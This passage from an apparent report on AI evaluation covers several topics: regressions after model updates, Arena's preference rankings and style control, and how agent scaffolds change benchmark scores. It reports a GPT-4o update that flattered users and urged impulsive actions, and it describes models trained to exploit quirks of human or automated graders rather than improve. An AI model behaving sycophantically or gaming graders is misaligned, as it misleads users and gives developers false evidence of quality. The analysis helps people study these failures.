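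Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that there was no evidence of lost capability. They argued that a model gets its capabilities from pre-training, the long and expensive first stage that developers do not repeat, while later fine-tuning affects whether the model displays them in response to a given prompt. They were right that the test gave no evidence of a loss, but this does not show that the capability survived. To show that, someone would have had to find a prompt that got the March results from the June version. Their argument is also weaker now than in 2023, since developers now build many skills through reinforcement learning after pre-training.

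The coding test had a similar flaw. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version added text around the code. A person could easily delete the extra text, but a product that ran the reply directly as code would stop working, even though the model could still program. Narayanan and Kapoor made this point themselves, and it is the best reason to take changes of behaviour seriously.

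Other results were mixed. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of opinion-survey questions in March and 23.4% in June, but its score on questions that require combining several facts rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. In *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou told Scientific American that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

### Prompts, training and default settings

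People adjust their prompts to a model by trial and error. If the old version was too brief, a user may have told it to explain everything in full, and a new version that is already thorough will give too long an answer when it gets the same instruction. Ma and colleagues saw something like this in the set of comments. A long prompt that explained what counts as toxic was the best of the four prompts for four successive models, but with the fifth model it scored 8.7 points lower than a short prompt with two examples.

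A test with a fixed prompt therefore favours the version the prompt was written for. The simpler prompt in the study of search results is based on work with an early GPT model, which may partly explain why GPT-5 mini did badly with it.

Training can also shift behaviour. When researchers trained models to be warmer, for example, the models became less accurate. Training for a new skill changes the same parameters that produced the old answers, and developers judge the result mostly by its average score. Yu and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash compare the written reasoning of older and newer versions of Gemini Flash in cases where only the older version had graded correctly. With the simpler prompt, it attributed 31% of the newer version's errors to giving too much weight to one keyword or detail, and 14% to applying the criteria too strictly. With the list of questions, it found that in 18%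 of the errors the newer version reasoned soundly but gave a grade that contradicted its reasoning. These percentages are rough, because a model classified the errors and the researchers checked only 50 cases by hand.

Sometimes an update makes results worse without changing the model. In the spring of 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. In one of them, on March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long periods of thinking made the program look frozen. Users could change it back, but most kept the new default even after Anthropic added notices about it. Anthropic restored the old default on April 7.

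The second change, on March 26, was supposed to delete the model's earlier reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it kept deleting the reasoning on every later turn. The agent kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier decisions, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The bug also stopped the system from reusing text it had already processed, which Anthropic believes is why some people's usage allowances ran out faster. On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction limiting final answers to 100 words and text between tool calls to 25. The instruction lowered results on one evaluation by 3%, and Anthropic removed it four days later.

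The changes affected different users at different times, so their combined effect looked like a vague general decline. They did not affect customers who used the same models through Anthropic's API, the interface that other companies' programs use.

### Faults in serving the model

Faults in the computers that run a model can also make it seem less intelligent. Between August and early September 2025, three such faults lowered the quality of Claude's answers. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the system sent some requests to the wrong servers, put odd characters or broken code into some answers, and chose lower-quality output too often.

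Few users met these faults at first. According to Anthropic's incident log, quoted by Willison (2025), the routing fault affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 and a larger share from August 29. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reported that it reached 16% of requests to that model in the worst hour, on August 31. A user might therefore have received a good answer and a bad one to the same question within minutes, even though the model's name and parameters had not changed. Many suspected that Anthropic was saving money at busy times, but the company denied ever lowering quality because of demand and blamed the bugs alone.

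*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025), OpenAI's report on complaints about its coding agent, found no single large fault to explain them. It attributed the complaints to a mixture of smaller faults and gradual shifts in behaviour, some of which new features had encouraged.

### Chance and changing expectations

An unchanged model may solve a task today and fail it tomorrow, because the software usually picks each token partly at random. Suppose a model always solves 70 tasks out of 100, always fails 10, and solves the other 20 half the time, for an average of 80. Over two runs, about 5 of those 20 tasks will succeed the first time and fail the second, which looks like a negative flip rate of 5/80, or about 6%. An 8% rate after an update would be mostly noise. To measure that noise, a tester has to run the old version twice and count the flips.

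Sheng and Lu avoided the problem by switching off the randomness, so that a version always gave the same answer to the same question. This makes the count repeatable, though two possible answers may have been so close that a trivial change could swap them. Ma and colleagues asked each question 20 times and found that 63.8% of the losses were on questions where the answers never varied, so most of those losses were probably real. For the search grades, the researchers ran the Gemini models three times and got nearly identical totals. The totals could match even if different grades were right each time, so some of the 2.3% for Gemini 3.8 Flash may be noise.

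Users change as well. Willison (2023) thought people were probably noticing GPT-4's flaws because the novelty had worn off. People also give a model harder work once they trust it, and someone who gets lucky on the first attempt will find the usual results disappointing.

That explanation was reasonable in 2023 but would have been wrong in 2026. Willison (2026) wrote that the complaints about Claude Code had real causes, though not in the models themselves. Anthropic had found the early complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and at first it did not reproduce the problem in its own tests. Widespread complaints are a good reason to investigate, but they do not identify the cause.

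A user can narrow down the cause by saving a few prompts with the old replies and rerunning the prompts several times. If the model still does well through the API but badly in the company's app, the app's settings or scaffold are the likely cause. If a reworded prompt restores the old quality, the new version behaves differently but can still do the task. If the new replies are as good as the saved ones, the user's expectations have probably risen.

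### Remedies and their limits

The simplest protection is to stay with the old version. Developers often sell dated versions, or snapshots, that they promise not to alter, so a business can keep using one until it has tested the replacement. But developers soon retire snapshots. Four of the five models that Ma and colleagues tested were already due for retirement when they wrote. A snapshot also doesn't protect against server faults or a new default in an app. In the worked example, staying with the old version keeps the 6.4 tasks that the update would have lost but forgoes the 11.4 it would have gained.

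Programmers guard against similar problems with regression tests, which they rerun after every change to check that what used to work still does. One failed test in ordinary software means there is a bug, but a language model's individual answers often flip, so Ma and colleagues recommend grouping similar cases and raising an alarm only when a group's score falls by more than a set amount. Among the programmers' discussions, 90% of the losses were on the toxic ones, so a separate score for those would have shown the problem much more clearly than the overall average.

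Such tests catch only what somebody thought to include. Several weeks of internal testing found nothing wrong with Anthropic's limit on the length of answers, and the company found the 3% drop only when it ran a wider set of evaluations after the complaints. Human reviewers, automated reviewers and several kinds of test missed the bug that deleted the model's reasoning, partly because it affected only sessions that had been idle for an hour. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions, and says it will introduce risky changes gradually. Small tests can also miss flips by luck. With a flip rate of 8%, there is about a one in five chance that the new version will pass all 20 tasks in a set that the old version passed.

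Another option is to use both versions and send risky tasks back to the old one. If it were known in advance which version would succeed at each task, the combination in the worked example would solve 91.4 tasks out of 100. Sending back a random tenth of the tasks would lower the total, because it would gain 0.64 tasks and lose 1.14. The approach therefore helps only if one can predict well enough which tasks the old version will solve and the new one will fail.

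Sheng and Lu tested several warning signs, including low confidence in the new version and large differences between the probabilities that the two versions gave to the same answer. No sign worked best everywhere. On MMLU-Pro, low confidence was good at picking out flips among questions the old version had got right. It ranked a random flip as riskier than a random non-flip 82% to 85% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But a real user does not know which questions the old version would get right. Over all the questions, the figure dropped to between 59% and 63%, presumably because the new version is also unsure about questions that both versions fail.

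They then tried sending the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model in three of the updates, judging risk by differences between the versions. This caught 27% to 31% of the flips, but accuracy changed by −0.3, 0 and +1.8 points. The one clear gain was about three tasks in a set of 164 programming tasks, and the researchers had chosen their measure of risk after seeing the results. The method also requires keeping both models running and access to internal probabilities that closed commercial models do not provide.

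Developers could instead train the new version to keep more of the old successes. Echterhoff and colleagues gave the new model extra training on each task, keeping it close to the ordinary updated model where it predicted the next token correctly and pulling it towards the old model's prediction where it didn't. For the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, this cut negative flips on HellaSwag by 41%, from 10.3% of all questions to 6.1%. Part of the drop came from higher accuracy, since a model with fewer wrong answers can have fewer negative flips. But wrong answers fell by only about 24%, so the training also specifically preserved old successes.

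The method worked much less well when the new model was far better than the old one. For two updates of Microsoft's small Phi models, the change in negative flips on HellaSwag ranged from a 5% fall to an 8% rise. On school maths, where Phi 1 had solved only 3% of the problems, training its successor to behave more like it lowered accuracy by 3 points. The method also needs both versions to divide text into tokens in the same way, and somebody has to repeat the training for every task. Users of open-weight models can do that themselves, but customers of a closed model depend on its developer, who may have little reason to spend money on preserving old successes while buyers compare average scores.

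## What preference rankings reward

Developers also compete on preference leaderboards, which have no answer key and rank models by people's choices between two models' answers. These rankings can therefore reflect tone, length and clarity, which fixed tests mostly don't measure, but they also reward anything else that makes an answer appealing at first reading.

### From votes to a rating

The best-known preference leaderboard is Arena, a company that began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of the research group LMSYS. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes. The site reveals the names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names appear do not count. Anyone can take part, and the voters include enthusiasts, students, researchers and software developers.

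Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. It gives each language model a single number for its strength. If model A has strength *a* and model B has strength *b*, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b))).

Two equally strong models each win half the time. A computer finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Two models that were never paired can still be compared through opponents they share, much as the Epoch Capabilities Index compares models through shared tests. The published ratings use a chess-like scale, on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. The formula uses the rating gap multiplied by ln(10)/400, or about 0.00576.

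Arena (2026) listed 427 models in its text ranking on November 22, based on 9.2 million votes. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 and Claude Fable 5.2 was eighth with 1,502. The gap of 25 points becomes 25 × 0.00576 = 0.144, so

P(Carbon beats Fable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.144)) ≈ 53.6%.

If 100 people compared answers from Carbon and Fable, about 54 would prefer Carbon's and 46 would prefer Fable's. Carbon's 7-point lead over the second-place model, Gemini 4 Argon, means a win rate of only 51%. It would take about 9,500 head-to-head votes to distinguish a lead that small from chance. For this reason, Arena also publishes a "rank spread", the best and worst positions each model could have within the margins of error.

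The order at the top is therefore a poor guide to how much difference people would notice between the models. Claude Opus 4.6, which joined the ranking in February, is one point above Fable 5.2, the leader on the Artificial Analysis index. No OpenAI model is in Arena's top ten, although GPT-6 Astra was close behind the leader on that index in October.

### What goes into a vote

Suppose someone asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. One model gives the right number of days in a single line. The other gives too many days, in a friendly answer with storage tips. Someone who knew the right number would probably vote for the first answer, but the person asking doesn't know it and could vote for the second. The vote records only which answer won, not the reason.

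In July 2026, Arena measured how closely votes track factual accuracy. Its software extracted 1.3 million checkable claims from about 130,000 text battles, and search agents estimated how likely each was to be true. They rated 87% of the claims as true. The average answer contained five claims, so if errors were independent, about half of five-claim answers would include at least one false claim (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50). Errors probably cluster in bad answers, which would make the real share lower.

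Models that won more votes were only slightly more factual. When Arena gave factual accuracy more weight in the ratings, most of the top models lost points. OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models rose or stayed level, Claude and Gemini models fell or stayed level, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 fell sharply. The Gemini results are compatible with the low hallucination rates of the Gemini 4 models, because those models came out later and Arena checked the claims models made in conversation rather than their answers to set questions. Arena now offers an optional ranking that gives factual accuracy a weight of 25%.

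Some influences on a vote are unrelated to either answer. In March 2026, Arena began turning some ordinary chats into battles partway through. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that voters in these battles favoured the model on the left, and that models had an advantage if they came from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena now estimates both effects and removes them from the ratings.

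### Style control

The same technique can separate a model's strength from its formatting. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control after users wondered why Claude models ranked so far below what their own experience suggested. For length, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b + γz))),

where *z* is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum, then rescaled, and γ is how strongly voters reward length. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens count as nearly equal, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens count as very different. LMSYS added similar terms for headings, bold text and lists. The computer estimates γ from the same votes as the strengths, so *a* and *b* describe how the models would do if their answers looked alike.

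Length mattered far more than the rest. Its coefficient was 0.249, against 0.031 for lists and less for headings and bold text. Between two equally strong models, a length advantage of one standard deviation raised the chance of winning from 50% to 56%. That is worth 43 rating points, and the whole top ten in November 2026 spans only 26. Controlling for length and formatting together changed these positions in August 2024:

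| Model | Rank without style control | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

All of these models are long out of date, and voters' tastes may have changed too. Arena still publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings with and without style control, so readers can see how far controlling for style moves any current model. In February 2026, an independent analyst, ascl1u, analysed 140,000 battles and found that style features explained only about 4% of the variation in individual votes. Word count was again the strongest predictor, bullet points slightly hurt a model's chances, and flattery made no detectable difference.

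An effect of 4% hardly matters for a single vote, but a model that always writes long answers gets the advantage in every battle, while the other influences on votes vary between battles and largely average out. A small, steady advantage can therefore decide the order of neighbouring models that are a few points apart.

LMSYS acknowledged that style control may take away credit a model deserves when it corrects for length. A worked solution to a maths problem, for example, is longer than a bare answer and often better. Style control also corrects only for features a program can count, which leaves out warmth and confidence. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival leaderboard that also adjusts for loading time. Whether to adjust depends on the reader's purpose. Someone who wants a model to write instructions for the public has good reason to value headings and lists, and would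 learn more from the uncorrected ranking.

### Private tests and selective release

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) argued that Arena's policy on unreleased models distorted the ranking. Companies could test several versions of a model privately under code names and publish only the score of the one they released. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most, and according to the paper, one company had tested 27 private versions. Every score includes some luck, so the highest of many scores is probably too high. In the paper's simulation, choosing the best of ten versions raised the score by about 100 points.

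Arena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary amount of variation and did not describe its site. Arena estimated that the boost was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it shrank towards zero as new votes arrived. It also said that it had published its testing policy in March 2024 and that any company could submit as many versions as capacity allowed.

The two figures differ because they rest on different assumptions. The best of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 100 points requires scores with a standard deviation of about 65 points. Chance alone would produce much less variation. With 3,000 votes per version, it moves a score by about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good versions would gain about 14 points, which is close to Arena's figure. A gain of 100 points is possible only if some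 versions are much better than others at winning votes.

Arena regards that kind of gain as legitimate, because its tests have helped the company find its best model. This is convincing only if the version that wins the most votes also serves users best. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick labelled "Experimental". Arena said in a statement, reprinted in Willison (2025), that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters. Arena then added the version Meta had released for download. More votes would not have solved the problem, since they would only have measured the customised version more precisely.

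Arena has changed its rules since then. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a score from private testing stays "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after the release. A company that wants a score listed before the release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. These rules address lucky scores and substituted models, but a company may still test several versions and release the one voters like best. Arena also has a financial interest in keeping such companies happy, because it sells them evaluations. By June 2026, its annualized revenue was $100 million.

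### Two reversals over GPT-4o

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. It started withdrawing the update four days later because the model had become sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

One of several causes of the sycophancy was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' reactions, a decision it later called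 wrong.

Training with the new reward had made the model better at winning approval. The user trial measured much the same thing, so it confirmed that gain but was poorly suited to catching the fault. People's immediate approval can also differ from their later judgement. Someone who asks for an opinion on an angry resignation letter may well give a thumbs-up to a model that calls it brave, and a week later regret sending it. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

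In ascl1u's analysis, flattery did not help models win on Arena, which is a little surprising. The measure of flattery may have been too crude to detect an effect. But Arena's voters also see a second answer beside the flattering one, and many are there to test models, while ChatGPT's users often want advice about their own lives. User preference can therefore be a fairly safe signal on Arena and a harmful one in ChatGPT.

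In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but so many paying customers objected that it reversed the removal within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers needed more time to move work such as developing creative ideas, and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. A critic quoted by VentureBeat saw the campaign as evidence of the problem, arguing that users fought the model's retirement because it catered to them so well.

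That may be true of some users, but it can't be a general reason to ignore them, because then every sign of satisfaction would count as a sign of manipulation. A novelist can tell OpenAI that one model's suggestions suit her book and another's do not, which it could not have learned from any benchmark. She is a much poorer judge of whether either model gives sound medical advice. In April, OpenAI had used approval to judge whether the model's behaviour was good for people, which users often can't tell on the spot. In August, users were mostly reporting which manner they liked to work with, and they were by definition right about that.

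OpenAI used the complaints in designing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and added settings for warmth and enthusiasm. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, when only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day. Business customers could use it in their own customised versions of ChatGPT until April 3, and OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that it remained available through the API. The 0.1% figure doesn't measure how much those users would lose. Most people also stay with an app's default model, just as most Claude Code users kept the default effort setting when Anthropic lowered it.

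### Models as graders

Collecting human votes is too slow for comparing hundreds of versions during training, so developers often have another model do the grading. The simplest method is to show a general-purpose model a request and two answers and ask which is better. The alternative is to train a reward model on past human votes to score each answer.

In July 2026, Arena introduced its own reward model, AutoEval. It scores a new model's answers to real requests from the site and simulates votes by comparing those scores with the scores of existing answers. It predicted human choices 8–10% more accurately than general-purpose judges such as GPT-5. For models released after its training data ended, its ranking correlated with the ranking from human votes at above 0.98. When two models were more than 10 points apart, it picked the higher-rated one over 90% of the time. No two neighbours in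 November's top ten are that far apart, so AutoEval is better at placing a new model near the right position than at determining which model is first.

The 0.98 measures agreement with voters, which is weaker evidence of quality than it sounds. A grader that learns from people who believed confident false answers will tend to reward such answers. Researchers have found that general-purpose judges also often favour longer answers, answers in a particular position, and answers in their own style. A tester can correct for position bias by running each comparison twice with the order swapped, and AlpacaEval, a benchmark that uses a model as judge, corrects for length in much the same way as style control. A judge's preference for its own style is harder to remove, though using judges from several companies helps.

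These faults do more harm when developers train models to score well with the grader. LMArena, now called Arena, said in 2024 that most language models were trained this way. Suppose a grader's score is the sum of an answer's real quality and an unrelated error, and the two vary equally. If a model writes 100 answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, that score will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average. On average, half of that gain will be quality and half will be error in the answer's favour. Training goes further than picking one answer, because the model can learn to exploit a consistent weakness in the grader every time.

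Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a case of this, in which a model exploits the quirks of human evaluators to look better without improving. Mowshowitz similarly complains that GPT-6.2 Astra aims at what an automated grader would mark highly. *The Leaderboard Illusion* also reported that training on Arena's data raised a model's score by 112%. Arena fairly objected that the test was Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 items judged by a model, and that the result was not evidence about human votes. Still, the experiment suggests how far training on the right data can raise a judge's score, and only a different kind of test could show whether the answers improved as much.

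### The case for votes, and their limits

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues called human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric" in *Chatbot Arena*. They had a point, because most of what people ask for, such as a wedding speech or an explanation of a tax letter, has no reference answer to grade against. Arena's voters also write their own requests, so a developer cannot simply have its model memorise the questions. And nobody can overrule the user on the parts of behavioural fit that are matters of taste, such as tone and length. A benchmark designer who sets the ideal answer at 200 words is guessing what users prefer, which a vote measures directly.

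Voters usually choose between two answers after a few minutes. They can judge a poem that quickly, but they have too little time to discover that a business plan rests on an invented market figure. They could check the facts before voting, but few have a reason to spend half an hour on it. Their votes are also weak evidence of what they would think of a model after a month, when they might have tired of its jokes or learned to work around its faults.

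The ranking also depends on what Arena's users tend to ask. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models may become overfitted to the formats and subjects common on Arena, and so do better there than elsewhere. A speaker from Meta, quoted by Willison, complained in 2025 that such rankings are often skewed towards things ordinary people do not do with a product. The complaint is plausible because Arena attracts people who enjoy testing models, though Meta had its own reasons to play down the site that year.

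Even if the voters were perfectly representative, their combined votes would not show which model is better for a particular person. Suppose 60% of voters always prefer model A's long answers and 40% always prefer model B's short ones. The formula puts A about 70 points ahead, a larger gap than the one between first and tenth place in November. It would give the same result if every voter found the two models nearly equal and chose A 60% of the time. Anyone could safely choose A in the second case, but in the first case A would be the wrong choice for 40% of people.

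Arena reduces this problem by publishing separate rankings for eight groups of occupations, including law, medicine and software, and another for expert-level requests. Expert-level requests made up only 5.5% of the total when that ranking began in November 2025. A lawyer will learn more from the legal ranking than from the overall one. But Arena assigns votes to the occupational groups by the subject of the request, so the legal ranking also includes votes from people who aren't lawyers, such as tenants asking about their deposits.

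## Why an agent's score is not the model's score

Arena's voters compare answers they can read in a few minutes, but an agent may work for hours, opening web pages, editing files and running programs. Its score depends on the model and also on the scaffold, the reasoning effort, the budget, the tools, the environment and the grader. Changing any of these other factors can change which model ranks first.

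### The parts of a configuration

Suppose a travel company tests agents on booking flights. The scaffold determines whether the model gets the airline's page as a picture or as text, and how much of the earlier pages it can still see. The budget limits how many steps the model may take. The website may crash halfway through, and the grader may check only whether a booking exists at the end. A model can fail such a test because it is bad at booking flights, or because the scaffold cut off the part of the page with the prices.

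A larger budget can make an ordinary agent design score well. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) retested three elaborate coding agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The agents debugged their own code, searched through alternative solutions or wrote reflections on their mistakes. The paper compared them with a simpler method, which reran the model up to five times whenever its code failed the example tests and made its output slightly more random each time. The best elaborate agent was not significantly more accurate than the simpler method, and one of the three cost over 50 times as much. The agents' designers had credited planning and reflection for gains that may have come from more attempts.

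### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Some of the same researchers then deliberately varied the parts of a configuration. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 agent runs with 9 models on 9 benchmarks, which cost about $40,000. The benchmarks cover web browsing, programming, scientific work and airline customer service. Earlier evaluations had tested four or more of these models with the same scaffold on only two of the nine benchmarks, so comparisons between models had rarely been like for like.

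Holding everything else constant was difficult. Some companies replaced a model with another version without changing its name or telling customers, and resellers could supply copies compressed to different degrees. When OpenAI removed one option from its interface, several scaffolds stopped working.

The researchers plotted accuracy against cost for each of the nine benchmarks and marked the Pareto frontier. The most expensive run was on the frontier for only one benchmark. Claude Opus 4.1, which had the highest token prices, reached it only on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents try to reproduce published research results using the original code. On average, less than a third of the models were on the frontier. Gemini 2.0 Flash was on it most often, for seven benchmarks, followed by GPT-5 and o4-mini on its low-effort setting, for four each.

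This frontier is stricter than the usual one because it allows for mixing agents. Suppose agent A solves 20% of tasks at $1 each, B solves 35% at $5 and C solves 60% at $9. Neither A nor C dominates B, but a user who sends half the tasks to A and half to C will solve 40% of them at an average of $5, so B is not on the frontier. The frontier also includes the option of using no agent, which costs nothing and solves nothing. A very cheap model can easily appear at the bottom of such a frontier, so Gemini 2.0 Flash's seven appearances mean that it was good value for its accuracy, not that it was accurate enough for any particular job.

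Prices also affect the result. When Kapoor and colleagues measured cost in tokens instead of dollars, Opus 4.1 reached the frontier on three of the eight benchmarks it was tested on. A price cut could therefore have moved Opus onto the frontier without any change in what it did. The price of OpenAI's o3, for example, had fallen by 80% since its release.

More reasoning gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. The paper's abstract reports that more effort reduced accuracy in most runs, but the count doesn't support that because it includes ties. The count also doesn't show that extra reasoning does harm. If effort made no difference, we would expect equal or lower scores in at least 18 of the 36 comparisons by chance. For the Claude models, "high" effort also meant a budget of only 4,096 reasoning tokens, which is small for a long task. In a separate test, GPT-6 Astra didn't gain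 from maximum effort when it ranked laboratory experiments. Despite the limits of the 36 comparisons, both results are good reasons not to pay for extra effort without a trial.

The scaffold had large effects. On Online Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on real websites, Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 to run in a scaffold called BrowserUse, while GPT-5 cost $171 in SeeAct, which works from screenshots. That is a ninefold difference in cost, but their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. Because both the model and the scaffold changed, this comparison can't show how much of the cost was due to each. More tellingly, the Claude models did better with BrowserUse and the OpenAI models did better with SeeAct, so testing every model in only one of these scaffolds would have favoured one company's models.

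Specialised scaffolds also usually beat a general-purpose one. With the same models, the scaffold built for CORE-Bench scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons, and the one built for fixing software bugs in 11 of 12. A company that buys a general agent based on a specialised agent's score may therefore get worse performance than it expected. The general-purpose scaffold was cheaper, however, in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

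### What is still current

Newer versions have replaced every model in the study, so its ranking doesn't help a buyer in December 2026. OpenAI has moved from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2, Anthropic from Opus 4.1 to Opus 5.5, and Google from Gemini 2.0 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The leaderboard grew somewhat after the paper came out, and by the spring of 2026 it held results from runs that had cost about $46,000 (Ndzomga, 2026, *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*).

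Ndzomga's study also provides some evidence that rankings are more robust than scores. It covers seven benchmarks from the leaderboard and Terminal-Bench 2.0, which had results for 101 agents in 23 scaffolds. The aim was to save money by running a new agent on only some of a benchmark's tasks and predicting its result on the whole set. When the new agent used a scaffold absent from the earlier data, the best predictions accounted for only 65% of the variation in scores, but the best method still put 90% of pairs of agents in the right order.

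This is reassuring for anyone who runs a leaderboard, but it doesn't show whether a model keeps its rank in a different scaffold. Ndzomga ranked agents, each a model combined with a scaffold, and checked whether part of a test gives the same order as the whole. The 10% of pairs in the wrong order are also likely to be agents close together in the ranking, which are the ones most buyers are choosing between.

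### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The clearest recent case of a scaffold effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar games. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, runs models in two setups. The standard setup gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter setup uses the memory features that each developer built for its own models. For OpenAI's models, these features keep hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarise the older part of a long game.

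OpenAI had argued for such a change in July 2026, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official setup discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It could see its past moves and short notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the setup also dropped the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut output tokens to a sixth.

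ARC Prize tested the next model, GPT-6 Astra, both ways at launch. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and total costs on games that are not public:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

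With the adapter, Astra scored higher with no reasoning than at maximum effort in the standard setup. Effort mattered a great deal in one setup and hardly at all in the other, so whether more reasoning helped Astra depended on the setup. Maximum effort was also the cheapest setting in both columns, although more effort usually costs more, presumably because a model that works out the rules sooner wastes fewer moves.

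The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* drew attention to the gap, but its headline overstates the harness's role. OpenAI had given GPT-5.6 Sol much the same memory features, but it scored only 38.3%, while Astra scored close to 100%. Most of that difference must come from the model, and the scaffold let Astra use an ability that GPT-5.6 Sol mostly lacked.

In November 2026, the choice of setup decided which company was ahead:

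| Model | Provider adapter | Standard setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% |

Most of these figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Fable's 97.7% is from ARC Prize's results list and must be an adapter score, since it is well above Fable's score in the standard setup. Mowshowitz gives that score as 79%, which would leave the order unchanged. OpenAI's model leads in one column and Anthropic's in the other, and Gemini 4 Argon drops from almost level with Fable to more than 30 points behind.

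One reading is that the adapter shows what a model can do. Developers train their models to work with certain memory features and sell the models with those features switched on, so removing them tests a model in a state few customers will use. On this view, 70.3% mostly measures how well Astra performs without those features.

ARC Prize defends the standard setup because it allows comparison. If every company brings its own scaffold, a higher score may come from better engineering around the model, and nobody can tell how much. Deciding what to write down is also a useful skill, and ARC Prize believes that a system with fully general intelligence should solve the games under these conditions. The standard setup also separates the models more clearly. Its scores are 31 points apart, while the three adapter scores are all within three points of 100%.

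But a common interface takes more away from a model that relies on keeping its reasoning than from one that writes good notes. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues distinguished testing for science from testing for a purchase. Researchers who want to know why one model learns faster than another need controlled conditions, even artificial ones. A buyer needs the score from the configuration they will use. For someone who plans to run Astra through OpenAI's own products, that is the adapter score. A firm whose own scaffold sends requests to whichever model is cheapest that week will learn more from the standard score.

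The worst mistake is to compare one model's adapter score with another's standard score. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI used its own setup to put GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of Claude Opus 5, whose official score was 30.16%. Strands Agents, which makes a rival scaffold, then reported 99.95% for Opus 5 in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*. Strands Agents was advertising its product, but its result shows that a ranking of two models means little when each side picks its own conditions. The same mistake can exaggerate progress. ARC Prize's results list has 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6, an apparent gain of 92 points in two months. In the standard setup, the gain was 55 points, from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still remarkable.

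### The same effect in office work

Puzzle games could be a special case, because so much depends on remembering earlier moves. Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *AppSci-Bench*, found similar effects when models did a more ordinary job, building a working agent for a business, such as one that checks suppliers' invoices against contracts. The model had to question a simulated customer about what the business needed, write the agent and submit it for testing on new data. Each model built every agent three times, and the score for each test case was the lowest of the three, so one broken build reduced the score for the whole task to zero.

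| Model | Common scaffold | Developer's own scaffold |
|---|---|---|
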